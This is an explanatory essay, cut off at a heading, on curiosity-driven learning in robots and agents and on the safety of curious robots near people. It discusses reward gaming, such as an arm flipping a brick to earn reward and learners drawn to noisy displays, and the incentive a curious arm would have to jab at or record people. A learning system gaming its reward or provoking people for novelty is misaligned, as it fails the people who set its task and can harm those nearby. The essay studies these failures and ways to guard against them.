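The hope that curiosity alone would produce development predates these studies. *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, a review of robot experiments, argues that curiosity produces ordered stages of behaviour and thought that no designer specified. In one of the field's standard examples, the robot dog on its play mat went from looking around to biting and hitting.

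In 2018 Nick Haber, Damian Mrowca and colleagues at Stanford tried this with a larger neural network. Their simulated agent moved around a room with a few objects and could push those within reach. Its world model learned to predict the effects of its actions, and a second network, the "self-model", learned to predict the size of the world model's errors. The agent chose the actions for which the self-model predicted the largest errors. Haber's group called the agent self-aware, which here means only that it kept track of its own prediction errors. Schmidhuber's 1991 program had done something similar on a smaller scale.

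The agent first learned how its own movements changed its view. It then paid more attention to objects, and when the room contained two, it learned to bring them together. Babies follow a similar sequence, exploring their own movements before they combine toys. What the agent learned also helped it recognise and locate objects in separate tests.

But the sequence may be due more to the room than to curiosity. Like the robot arm, the agent gets far more data about its own motion than about objects, so a learner that moved at random would probably also master its own motion first, then take much longer to learn about objects. Curiosity would then mainly explain how quickly the agent moved on to objects.

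### One curve, several causes

Other known mechanisms also produce the patterns that curious machines and children share in these studies. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that children learn by a mechanism similar to the machines'. It would be stronger evidence if no other known mechanism produced the patterns.

The U-shaped curve is the clearest case. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland produced this curve with a network that learned English past tenses from pairs of words. The network had no body, reward or curiosity. Critics replied that the dip came from the training schedule, which began with a few mostly irregular verbs and then added hundreds of mostly regular ones at once. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman later got dips without such a sudden increase. Tinker and colleagues cite this work and present their result as a similar process in a new setting. In all these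 models, a network learns a general rule and a few exceptions with the same connections, which may be enough to produce the curve.

Play-like behaviour also has more than one source. In an experiment at MIT, 13 copies of Eko, an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island with cubes, a rock and a ring, but no task or reward. Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it’s left alone* reports that they stacked blocks, drew constellations with them and invented a version of basketball. One cancelled its juggling record because it had caught the objects too quickly to count, and started again under stricter rules.

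Eko's play looks more like a child's than anything the crane did, but its mechanism is further from a child's than the crane's was. The language model did not change during the 30 hours. The agent wrote its discoveries in text files and reread them later. Its idea of what to do on an island presumably came from the human writing the model was trained on, which includes a great deal about games.

Nathan Cloos, the study's lead author, goes further in ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, arguing that the agents' play shares some causal mechanisms with human and animal play because it made them better at new tasks. The improvement itself is well supported. elDiarioAR's *Una IA abandonada en una isla desierta virtual inventa sus propios juegos* reports that experienced agents carried an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point, compared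 with 3.5 for fresh copies. When the researchers deleted the note on how to make extra blocks, the average number of towers fell from six to two.

The deletion shows that the agents used what they had found out while playing, but not that a child's play works the same way, since many kinds of practice improve later performance. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the models might really be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish it.

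### Tests that could tell the mechanisms apart

Researchers can learn more by changing something that should have different effects under the competing explanations. For the U-shaped curve, the obvious experiment is to give the swapped commands to robots without curiosity. If the dip is just as deep but comes later, the network causes it, not curiosity. The team has published its code, training records and many of its trained networks as *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"*, so another laboratory could run this experiment without building anything.

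A related experiment could separate the effect of the curiosity reward from that of the experience it leads a robot to gather. A robot without curiosity would train on the recorded attempts of a curious one. If it learned as fast, the benefit of curiosity would lie entirely in the data. Psychologists can run a similar experiment with children by letting one child choose what to try with a toy and showing another child the same events in the same order.

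The most useful experiments on what children find rewarding are those in which the theories predict different choices. For example, a child or a robot could choose among a lamp that flickers at random, a lamp whose switch it already understands, and a box whose latch it could learn to open.

| If the learner seeks | It should prefer |
|---|---|
| Surprise | The flickering lamp, for as long as it flickers |
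| Learning progress | The box, until it can open it reliably |
| Empowerment | The switch at first, and the box as well once it can open it |
| Variety of states | Each in turn, with no lasting favourite |

Preferences for surprise, learning, control and novelty overlap in ordinary play. A child who opens a box gets all four, so recordings of free play, like those from Crafter, cannot separate them. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) take a step toward separating them by studying how people choose what to intervene on. They report that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable an outcome is and how much it varies.

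Such a test is fair only if the researchers fix each model's settings beforehand. With enough adjustable weights, like the separate values of η for touch, sight and voice in the crane, a model can match almost any average preference once the results are known. The evidence would be more convincing if a model fitted to a child's first ten choices predicted the next ten better than the other models did, and also predicted when the child would get bored and walk away.

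## Curiosity compared with reward-driven learning

An engineer who wants a robot arm to put blocks in a box can reward it for doing so, let it explore freely first, or combine the two. In reward-driven learning, only extrinsic reward strengthens a behaviour. The arm may still try random actions and have a forward model, but it gets no reward for learning something new unless its score on the task also goes up.

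| | Reward-driven learning | Curiosity-driven learning |
|---|---|---|
| What people specify | A score for each task | One rule for the intrinsic reward, then a score or goal for each task the robot is to do after play |
| Data needed | Little if every small improvement raises the score, a great deal if points are rare | A long period of play, then less practice on each task |
| What the robot learns | A policy for one task, and perhaps a model of whatever lies on the way to the reward | A broader model, much of which it may never use |
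| Transfer | Mostly to variations of the same task | To different tasks in similar surroundings |
| Typical failure | Earning points without doing the task | Collecting novelty that teaches it nothing |

A good score is hard to write. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the designer's job as translating abstract goals into concrete numbers. A rule that gives a point for every block in the box is easy to write, but an untrained arm will almost never earn a point. The designer can add points for moving the gripper towards the block and the block towards the box, but each addition is a guess about how to do the task. An arm that earns points for closeness may push the block against the outside of the box and leave it there.

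Curiosity-driven learning delays this work until after the robot has played. It also adds work, because someone has to choose the sensors, the encoder and the formula for the intrinsic reward.

### Ten correct choices in a row

The case for curiosity is strongest when rewards are rare. Suppose a task requires ten two-way choices in a row, and a wrong choice ends the trial. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or once in 1,024 trials on average. Every trial before the first success earns zero. The critic learns to predict zero, which matches each trial's total, so the program doesn't make any action more likely. Until the robot first succeeds, it is no better on its thousandth trial than on its first. In about 37 per cent of runs, it won't have succeeded once in 1,024 trials.

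Suppose the robot also receives an intrinsic reward for each new step it reaches. Half of all first choices are right, so it soon reaches the second choice and earns a reward. Training makes the correct first choice more likely, and the robot then reaches the second choice often enough to learn it too. The reward for early steps fades as they become familiar, but the robot keeps taking them because they lead to steps that still earn a reward.

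If the curious robot needs ten successes to learn each step, it needs about 20 trials per step and 200 for the whole sequence. For a sequence of twenty steps instead of ten, it needs about 400 trials, while the random robot needs over a million to succeed once. At 20 seconds per trial, including the reset, the curious robot takes a little over two hours and the random one takes eight months.

The example favors curiosity because wrong choices lead nowhere. Suppose each wrong choice led to another pair of choices instead. The robot would face 1,024 different endings, all equally new, with a reward at only one of them. Even if it never repeated an ending, it would need about 512 trials on average, half as many as choosing at random would take. Curiosity helps a great deal when new things tend to lie on the way to the goal, but much less when they are everywhere.

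### Weighing the two rewards

Most systems that use both kinds of reward add them together:

r = r_ext + β × r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts.

If β, the weight on intrinsic reward, is too small, curiosity can't outweigh even minor penalties. Engineers often subtract a little reward for every movement to protect the motors. Suppose that penalty is 0.01 and each new step has an intrinsic reward of 1. With β at 0.001, a movement that reaches a new step earns 0.001 but loses 0.01, so the robot learns to keep still.

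If β is too large, the robot neglects the task. Suppose the arm earns 1 point for putting the block in the box, which takes ten turns, while the flickering screen gives a surprise reward of 4 per turn, multiplied by β. Ten turns at the screen then earn 40β, which is 0.4 points if β is 0.01 and 4 points if β is 0.1. The arm earns more by watching the screen whenever β is above 0.025, but the engineer can't calculate that threshold without already knowing how long the task takes and how much noise the room contains.

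An intrinsic reward that fades does less lasting harm, since the task reward eventually outweighs it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a persistent bonus can bias the policy away from the best solution, and how engineers can shrink the bonus's weight, β, over time. But if β reaches zero before the robot has found the task's reward, the robot has only random search left to find it.

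### Playing 48 games without a score

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained learners on curiosity alone, without any task reward, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the games' scores only to measure the results. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, giving the learner a point for every moment it survives is enough to produce a high score.

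With features like those ICM uses, the curious learner outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In some games it came close to learners trained on the score. Curiosity can raise the score in a game like Breakout because the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball hits more of them, which keeps the game hard to predict. Losing returns the player to the full wall of bricks, which the learner has seen so often that it is predictable, so the learner avoids losing.

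A curiosity-driven agent found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. when trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. A simulated four-legged robot trained with curiosity learned something like walking, without any reward for covering ground.

However, beating a random player is easy, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious learner did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to higher scores because game designers follow each success with something new to keep players going. Kitchens and workshops aren't designed that way, so the 75 per cent probably overstates how well a robot would do.

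The same study included a task much like the ten choices, the nine-room maze described earlier. Curious learners usually learned to reach the last room, but a learner rewarded only for getting there did not find it in any trial. The team also tested curiosity on five Atari games with rare points, giving it a weight of 0.01 without tuning, and it raised the score in four.

### Sixty games with a score

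Those five games were a favourable sample. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such bonuses help across the whole Atari collection. Earlier papers had paired each new bonus with a different learning algorithm and a different amount of training, so it was unclear whether the gains came from the bonus, the algorithm or the training. The 2020 study trained every bonus with the same algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. It compared ICM, RND and two methods based on visit counts against ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner usually takes the action it estimates to be best but occasionally takes a random one.

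In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both counting methods averaged close to 5,000 points, while ε-greedy did poorly and ICM did only slightly better. In the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore with rare rewards, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the exploration bonuses and ε-greedy, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy clearly scored higher. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others.

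The team tested two possible explanations for this result. Researchers usually chose a bonus's settings using Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made the bonus encourage too much exploration in easier games. Choosing the settings using five other games hardly changed the results. Extending training to a billion frames on the hard games did not help either.

Part of the explanation is that the label "hard" was out of date. Researchers had applied it to games where an older algorithm failed with random exploration, but Rainbow could manage several of them without help. This means that researchers had relied too heavily on one game that suited their methods. It doesn't refute the argument from rare rewards, because a maze or a lock with ten choices remains hard for any learner that searches at random.

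Curiosity later contributed to a much stronger Atari result. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) trained a family of policies with different values of β and learned which to use in each game. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set. But it needed about 78 billion frames, or some 40 years of continuous play, which is far more experience than a robot arm could practically collect.

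### Letting the program set the weight

Agent57 chooses among fixed weights. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight continuously by checking whether curiosity is costing the learner points. Their program, EIPO, trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on

(1 + α) × r_ext + r_int

Dividing by 1 + α shows that this is equivalent to setting β to 1 / (1 + α). The program raises α when the second policy earns less task reward than the first, which gives curiosity less weight, and it lowers α when curiosity helps with the task. Running both policies separately would double the data needed, so the program uses data from one to estimate how well the other would do.

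A small test shows the problem EIPO is meant to solve. A learner that could see only a few squares around itself earned points for staying at a spot at the top of a map. A corridor along the bottom contained dots that changed position in every episode. A learner with the usual RND bonus spent its time among the dots and did worse than one with no curiosity bonus. EIPO did better than both. It favoured curiosity for roughly the first half-million steps, then shifted towards the task once it had found the points.

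Chen and colleagues then tested learners on 61 Atari games. A learner with RND had a 49 per cent chance of beating one trained on the game's score alone, which agrees with what Taïga's group had found. With EIPO the chance was 65 per cent. No fixed weight worked in every game. Making the two rewards about equal in size helped a lot in James Bond but hurt performance in Yars' Revenge. EIPO also beat a weight that shrank on a fixed schedule, though only in 59 per cent of comparisons, and its advantage was less consistent when the team replaced RND with ICM.

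A single weight on the curiosity reward treats all situations alike, even if exploring from one room often leads to the goal and exploring from another never does. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a small network trained to give each state its own weight, β. The network learns to make the weighted curiosity reward high in states that precede a high task reward and low elsewhere. They report faster and steadier learning than with fixed weights in simple grid worlds with rare rewards.

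Their method can't help the robot reach its first success. In the ten-choice task, every trial earns zero until the robot gets all ten choices right, so the network can't correlate curiosity with reward. A second term in its training then holds every β near its starting value, and the robot behaves as if the weight were fixed. The chosen starting value therefore still determines how curious the robot is before its first success, when curiosity matters most.

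### Counting the cost of play

More recent comparisons test whether play prepares a learner for later tasks. The broadest, by Keller and colleagues, covers 24 intrinsic rewards. During play, intrinsic reward alone determined the choice of actions. A separate part of the program learned to predict the task's reward from the recorded experience, and a task policy was trained on those predictions using experience simulated by the world model. The team compared this policy with that of a learner that had pursued the task reward throughout.

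On 25 tasks that involved controlling a simulated body from its joint sensors, training on many of the intrinsic rewards worked as well as training on the task itself. The intrinsic rewards did much worse in Craftax, a version of the survival game Crafter, where the best reached 51 per cent of the task-trained learner's score. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's structure. A world model can learn physics from almost any movement, but making a stone pickaxe depends on a series of earlier achievements that the learner has to discover and remember.

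In Craftax, play was more useful as preparation for practice. The team kept the world model and the recorded experience, discarded the policy, and gave the learner 500,000 steps on the task. With the best intrinsic reward, the learner scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The latter needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

However, the play itself took 5 million steps, so the curious learner needed 5.5 million in total to reach the level the other learner reached in 3.1 million. If later tasks benefited equally, the totals after two tasks would be 6 million and 6.2 million, and each further task would save another 2.6 million. On these figures, playing first saves steps overall only if the robot will learn more than one task in the same surroundings.

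In Craftax, training the task policy for longer inside the world model improved it up to a point, but made it worse at learning from real practice afterwards. The team suspects that the model simulated familiar situations well but those needed for further progress poorly, so longer training fixed the policy in behavior it had already learned.

*Remember to be Curious* compares the two approaches in 3D scans of real buildings, a setting closer to household robotics. Earlier programs were rewarded for adding area to a floor map, a score that people had designed for exploring. After 1,024 steps in one set of scans, the best earlier program with only an ordinary camera had seen 69 per cent of the surfaces, and the best with a depth sensor had seen 75 per cent. The curious learner also saw 75 per cent, and it didn't need a depth sensor once trained. Goli and colleagues say that learners rewarded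 for floor area spend too long inspecting corners instead of moving on to the next room. But the curious learner also had a better memory than the older ones, so its reward may not be the only reason it did well. The team also fine-tuned the same policy to pick up apples and to find the place shown in a photograph.

Curiosity can still save time when the task is fixed and both learners practise it from the start. In the Okinawa experiment, it roughly halved the training needed to follow commands. All of these comparisons took place in simulation.

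### Who writes the reward

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the most ambitious claim for reward-driven learning. It proposes that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce perception, knowledge, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence. One example is a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger. To do so, it must recognize nuts, climb, remember where it buried its food and keep other squirrels away from it. By the same reasoning, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to predict how its movements affect plates.

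On this view, curiosity needs no special reward. If exploring brings more reward in the long run, a good enough learner will explore. Silver and his colleagues add that prediction alone can't be sufficient, because even a perfect forward model doesn't determine what a robot should do. This is a sound objection to relying on a forward model alone, but it doesn't apply to the systems described here, which all have a reward as well.

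The proposal's weakness is that it gives no guarantee of how much experience a learner will need, and the ten-choice task shows how much that can matter. A reward that may be enough in principle for a robot with a million trials could be useless for one with a thousand.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun argues that trial and error with rewards is far too slow to account for most of what people and animals know. In his design, a machine learns a predictive world model mainly by watching, without any reward. A cost module then computes how uncomfortable each predicted situation would be, and the machine plans the actions that lead to the least discomfort. Engineers permanently build drives into one part of this module, such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. Another part, a critic, learns to predict discomfort further ahead.

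LeCun calls the built-in part an intrinsic cost, but he uses "intrinsic" more broadly than this field does. A penalty for a flat battery doesn't depend on what the robot has learned, so it belongs with the pain signal that Schmidhuber counted as extrinsic. LeCun also suggests that engineers could include a drive towards new situations, which would be curiosity in the usual sense.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because both rely on reward. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so LeCun's machine, which minimizes a cost, also maximizes a reward. Intrinsic rewards are rewards too, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites evidence that brains process intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in similar ways, or at least in highly overlapping circuits. The positions differ mainly on who specifies the reward and how much a robot should learn before the reward starts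 to matter.

Singh's earlier work suggests that a person need not write the reward function. He worked with Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, using a computer to search through many possible reward functions for a simulated animal and keep those that led the animal to eat the most over its lifetime. When boxes held food only in the second half of life, the best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the animals practised while the boxes were still empty. The search found something like curiosity because it helped with eating. This supports *Reward is enough*, since a single measure of success produced the drive. It also supports the paper's critics, because an animal rewarded only for eating ate less over its lifetime.

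In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and that the machine could learn which measurable signals to pursue, using the user's feedback to correct itself. PILLAR-Robots planned to set its purposes in a similar way. A household robot will probably need some arrangement of this kind whichever side is right, because neither a factory engineer's design nor a curiosity formula includes details of the owner's home, such as where the cups are kept.

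### How leading robots learn in 2026

Companies and laboratories use curiosity very little in the training methods they have published for their most capable robots. To teach a robot to handle objects, engineers usually start with a large network pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate people who operate robots remotely. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such demonstrations for its model π0 in 2024. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models also combine a large pretrained model with demonstrations.

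Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses a task reward. For π*0.6, announced in November 2025, Physical Intelligence had robots attempt tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these labels to predict how close the robot was to finishing, and the policy learned to favour actions that increased the predicted progress. The company reports that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures.

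Walking robots rely more on reinforcement learning, almost all of it in simulation. Thousands of simulated copies of a robot earn reward for moving at the commanded speed and lose some for falling, wasting energy or jerking their joints. Engineers vary friction and weight from copy to copy so that the policy will also work on a physical machine. The reward often has a dozen or more terms, and people adjust them all by hand.

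World models can learn without rewards or demonstrations of the task. Meta trained the encoder behind V-JEPA 2-AC on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained its predictor on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The world action models described earlier combine prediction of this kind with imitation. People choose the recordings in both cases, so neither approach uses curiosity.

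Some narrower work does use curiosity. In 2023, Clemens Schwarke and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a robot with wheels on its legs to stand upright and open doors. The task reward was a single point for success, and an RND bonus, computed only on selected parts of the robot's state, led the robot to earn it. After training in simulation, the robot opened a real door more than 15 times in a row. Combining the two rewards worked as supporters of the approach had promised. The team didn't have to design a dozen smaller rewards, although they did have to decide what the robot should be curious about.

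The ten-choice task suggests why the leading systems manage without curiosity. One demonstration shows all ten correct choices, so the robot never has to search for them. If a company can pay people to operate robots for thousands of hours, rare rewards are much less of an obstacle. But demonstrations don't show what happens after a mistake, and nobody can demonstrate every task in every home. *PlayWorld* suggests that play could help with both problems, but it is not yet known whether curiosity would choose better play than a language model does.

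### Gaming a score and chasing novelty

Curiosity and reward-driven learning typically fail in different ways. In a 2017 experiment at DeepMind, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. One of their rewards was given for raising the bottom face of the first brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raises the bottom face without stacking anything. Researchers call this gaming the reward, meaning that the policy earns the reward as written without doing what people intended.

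A curious robot has no assigned task to misread, but its reward is still a proxy for learning. The noisy television is the best-known case of reward without learning, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the problem is more general. It describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the learner makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark from then on. If the learner plays instead, the display keeps showing digits and random colours by a rule the learner already knows.

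Inspecting is the better way to learn. The learner hears the alarm whether it inspects or plays, and it could generate sequences just like the display's by tossing coins. But a learner that plays cannot tell from silence, however long, whether the alarm will ring later. A reward for surprise still favours playing. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise on average whether the learner inspects or plays. After that, each random colour on the live display adds another bit, while the dark display adds nothing.

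Viteri and colleagues prove that policies that maximize surprise reward always skip the inspection, however much weight the learner gives to the future. Policies that maximize empowerment also skip it under the usual ways of adding up reward over time, because the buttons still control the digits. Policies that maximize a reward for rarely seen observations skip it too, over any period of 64 steps or more.

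These results concern the best possible policy for each reward, so better training wouldn't fix the failures. They come from an environment that the team built to make the rewards fail, and they don't show how often a workshop would resemble it. Some rewards pass the test. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the learner gives each of them some probability, the total information gained, without discounting later gains, always ranks a strictly better explorer higher. But calculating that total exactly for a physical robot is impractical, which is why researchers approximate it.

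Both failures happen because the policy maximizes the reward it receives, not what the reward was meant to encourage. Popov's team could see that the brick was upside down. The problem is harder to notice when a robot plays with a live display, because the robot looks busy, its reward stays high, and there is no finished task to compare with the score. Finding out whether the robot is learning anything requires testing its forward model on actions it didn't choose.

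## Keeping a curious robot safe around people

A robot arm rewarded for seeking out what it can't predict may spend a day watching a flickering screen, which harms nobody. If a person is the hardest thing in the room to predict, the same reward can lead the arm to startle, touch or follow them.

An ordinary factory arm repeats a few movements, so engineers can check each one before anyone comes near. They can't do this for a curious arm, because it chooses the actions whose results it can predict least accurately. If its model can't predict where a push will send a heavy box, it can't predict whether the box will land on someone's foot. The model is also least accurate when objects touch, and contact is how robot arms injure people. Rewarding the arm for surprise increases the danger by favouring large, fast movements.

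### When provoking a person pays

Suppose somebody is reading at the arm's table with one hand resting near the block. When the arm jabs towards the hand, the hand jerks back 10 or 30 cm with equal probability. Otherwise it stays still. At first the model predicts that the hand won't move. The best possible prediction for a jab is 20 cm, which is always wrong by 10 cm. If each jab halves the gap between the model's prediction and the best one, as each push did for the block, the average rewards are as follows.

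| Jab | Surprise reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 |
| 3 | 125 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 106.25 | 4.69 |

The first push of the block earned 9 for surprise or 6.75 for progress, so under either reward the arm does better by jabbing at the hand. The surprise reward for jabbing never falls below 100. The progress reward fades after the person has flinched several times, but it can return, because someone who has put up with four jabs may start to shout or push the arm away, which gives the model something new to learn. An empowerment reward doesn't protect the person either, because the robot can influence a hand that moves at every jab just as it can influence a lamp with a switch.

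There is no well-known case of a physical robot learning to tease people, but the incentive follows from the formulas, none of which includes a term for what the person wants. A limit on contact force wouldn't help, since the arm never touches the hand.

### What a curious robot records at home

A household robot has a camera and usually a microphone, and it stores their recordings to train its model. If it is rewarded for unfamiliar percepts, it seeks out whatever it has seldom recorded. After a week, it gets almost no reward for recording the hallway, but a lot for recording a closed bedroom, an open letter or a family argument. The events people most want to keep private are often rare, so novelty is a particularly bad guide to what a robot should look at.

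Robots without curiosity have already caused this kind of harm. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through contract workers who labelled them for training. A curious robot would also have an incentive to collect such pictures.

To protect people's privacy, engineers can store recordings only on the robot, keep it out of some rooms and blur faces before saving an image. Deleting an image later may not remove everything the network learned from it. Removing people from the training data altogether also protects their privacy, but a model that has never learned how people move can't help the robot stay out of their way.

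### Practising in simulation first

In a simulator, the arm can make its worst mistakes without hurting anyone, and it can learn how its own joints and most rigid objects behave before it works near a person. But a simulated person reacts only in ways a programmer wrote or a network learned from recordings. An arm could learn to predict a simulated reader who always pulls her hand back, then encounter a real one who reaches forward to grab the gripper.

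Curiosity also makes it riskier to move a robot arm from the simulator to the real world. The arm's predictions fail wherever the simulator was wrong, so a reward for surprise drives it toward those situations. The engineer can switch off the intrinsic reward before the robot meets people. The robot then behaves like any other trained machine, but it no longer seeks out what it needs to learn about its new surroundings, which was the reason for making it curious.

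### Limits on force and speed

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. The new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066 (2016), an earlier document on robots that share a workspace with people. These rules give engineers two main ways to protect people when no fence separates them from the arm.

One way to protect people is to keep a minimum distance between them and the robot, based on how fast the two can close the gap. Suppose the sensors need 0.1 seconds to detect a person and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual design speed, covers 64 cm in that time. If the arm travels 25 cm before it stops, the minimum distance is 89 cm, plus an allowance for sensor error. This works for any arm, curious or not, but the arm will stop whenever somebody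 comes close enough to hand it something.

The other way is to allow contact and limit how hard it can be. ISO/TS 15066 sets a separate limit for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons (N) for pressing on the chest or the hand and 65 N for the face. A brief blow to the chest or hand may reach twice the pressing limit, but the document gives no such allowance for the face. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, it treats the body part as a spring:

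v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the highest allowed force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two masses through 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, the document's figures for the chest (a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre) give a top speed of about 0.63 metres per second. The top speed for the hand (0.6 kg and 75 N per millimetre) is higher, about 1.4 metres per second, because a free hand is light and gives way.

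These limits are the most dependable protection on the list, because engineers can enforce them in a part of the controller that the policy can't change, whatever action the robot chooses. But they depend on somebody knowing what the robot will be holding. In a factory, engineers examine each tool and workpiece beforehand, whereas a robot at play chooses its own objects. If it picks up a screwdriver, a force of 140 N on a tip of 0.1 square centimetres produces a pressure of 1,400 N per square centimetre, several times what the document allows anywhere on the hand. The limits also don't prevent the arm from gently tipping over a kettle.

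### A budget for harm

An engineer can also include harm in what the robot learns. In constrained reinforcement learning, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must solve

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c is the cost, the sums run over one episode, and d is the budget. The cost could be 1 for every contact above the force limit and 0 otherwise. Many programs solve this by training the policy on r − λc. They raise λ while the average cost is above the budget and lower it when the cost is below.

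A fixed penalty of 50 for startling the reader would not deter an arm that gets a reward of at least 100 for each jab, and the engineer would have to know the rewards in advance to choose a better penalty. With a budget, λ keeps rising until the penalty for jabbing outweighs the reward.

However, the budget limits only an average. With d at 0.01, an arm that runs 1,000 episodes a day may exceed the force limit ten times a day and still meet the constraint. A curious arm has good reason to use the whole allowance, because the risky actions are often the ones its model is most uncertain about. The arm also has to exceed the force limit before λ can rise. A person standing next to the arm can be hurt while it is still learning, and *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that many algorithms for such problems do not ensure safety during that period, even if the final policy keeps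 within the budget.

### Filters that override the policy

A safety filter checks each action the policy selects and changes the unsafe ones before they reach the motors. If the arm is about to swing at one metre per second towards somebody's shoulder, the filter might slow the swing or redirect it. Engineers can add a filter to almost any learning program without retraining it.

A safety filter can cause a curious robot to be rewarded for triggering it. Suppose the policy selects a fast swing and the filter slows it down, but the program stores the fast swing. The forward model then predicts the result of a fast swing, so the prediction error is large and the robot earns a surprise reward. Storing the action that the arm actually carried out solves this particular problem.

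As and colleagues object more generally that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad. The policy may keep choosing actions that the filter blocks, so the arm stays at the limit of what it is allowed to do and gathers almost no new experience. A filter also needs its own way to recognise danger. Distance from a person is fairly easy to measure, but it is hard to tell from a camera image whether a mug contains hot tea.

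### Simulating the consequences before moving

Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that look further ahead than a simple filter does. Each robot carries a simulator of itself, its surroundings and the other moving things nearby. Before the robot acts, this "consequence engine" predicts how each available action would affect the robot and everybody else, and allows only those with acceptable results. The robot repeats this process as it moves.

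In an experiment published in 2014, small wheeled robots stood in for people. When one of them headed for a hole, the robot with the consequence engine predicted the fall and moved into its path to divert it. This worked reliably with a single robot in danger. When two headed for the hole at once, the rescuer often switched from one to the other, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. In a later study, Christian Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner sent a robot through a corridor among other moving robots and compared predicting what would happen with only reacting to whatever came close.

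The approach suits this problem well, since a robot that predicts a flinch could rule out the jab. But engineers wrote the rules in Winfield's simulators for a flat floor and simple movements. A curious robot that used its own learned model as the simulator would rely on it most where the model had the least data. The program also has to score the predicted outcomes, and in 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a small change to the scoring turned a robot that helped a person into one that competed with them. A robot can use the same predictions of how people will react to help or to compete, and a curiosity reward would lead it to use them to find the biggest reaction.

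### Exploring only where the worst case is acceptable

Pessimistic safe exploration accounts for an inaccurate model by letting the robot take an action only if the worst plausible outcome is acceptable. The model must therefore output its uncertainty along with each prediction.

A robot can use 140 N as the limit for any contact with a person and treat three standard deviations above the predicted force as the worst plausible force.

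| Action | Predicted force (N) | Standard deviation (N) | Worst plausible force (N) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm push on the familiar block | 60 | 20 | 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 | Yes |
| Push on an unfamiliar box | 50 | 40 | 50 + 3 × 40 = 170 | No |
| Softer push on the same box | 30 | 35 | 30 + 3 × 35 = 135 | Yes |

The rule rejects the first push on the box, even though its predicted force is lower than that of the push on the block and the robot would learn more from it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this push would exceed 140 N about once in 82 attempts, or roughly once every seven minutes at one action every five seconds. The push on the block would exceed the limit about once in 32,000 attempts.

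The robot then uses curiosity to choose among the remaining actions. A reward for uncertainty favours the softer push on the box (standard deviation 35) over the push on the block (20). Because the softer push resembles the firmer, informative one, practising it makes the model more certain about both. When the standard deviation for the firmer push has fallen to 30, its worst plausible force is exactly 140 N and the rule allows it.

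This works only for uncertainty that practice can reduce. If the force varies because a person sometimes leans on the box, the standard deviation may never fall to 30, and the arm should never make the firmer push.

### How ActSafe applies the rule

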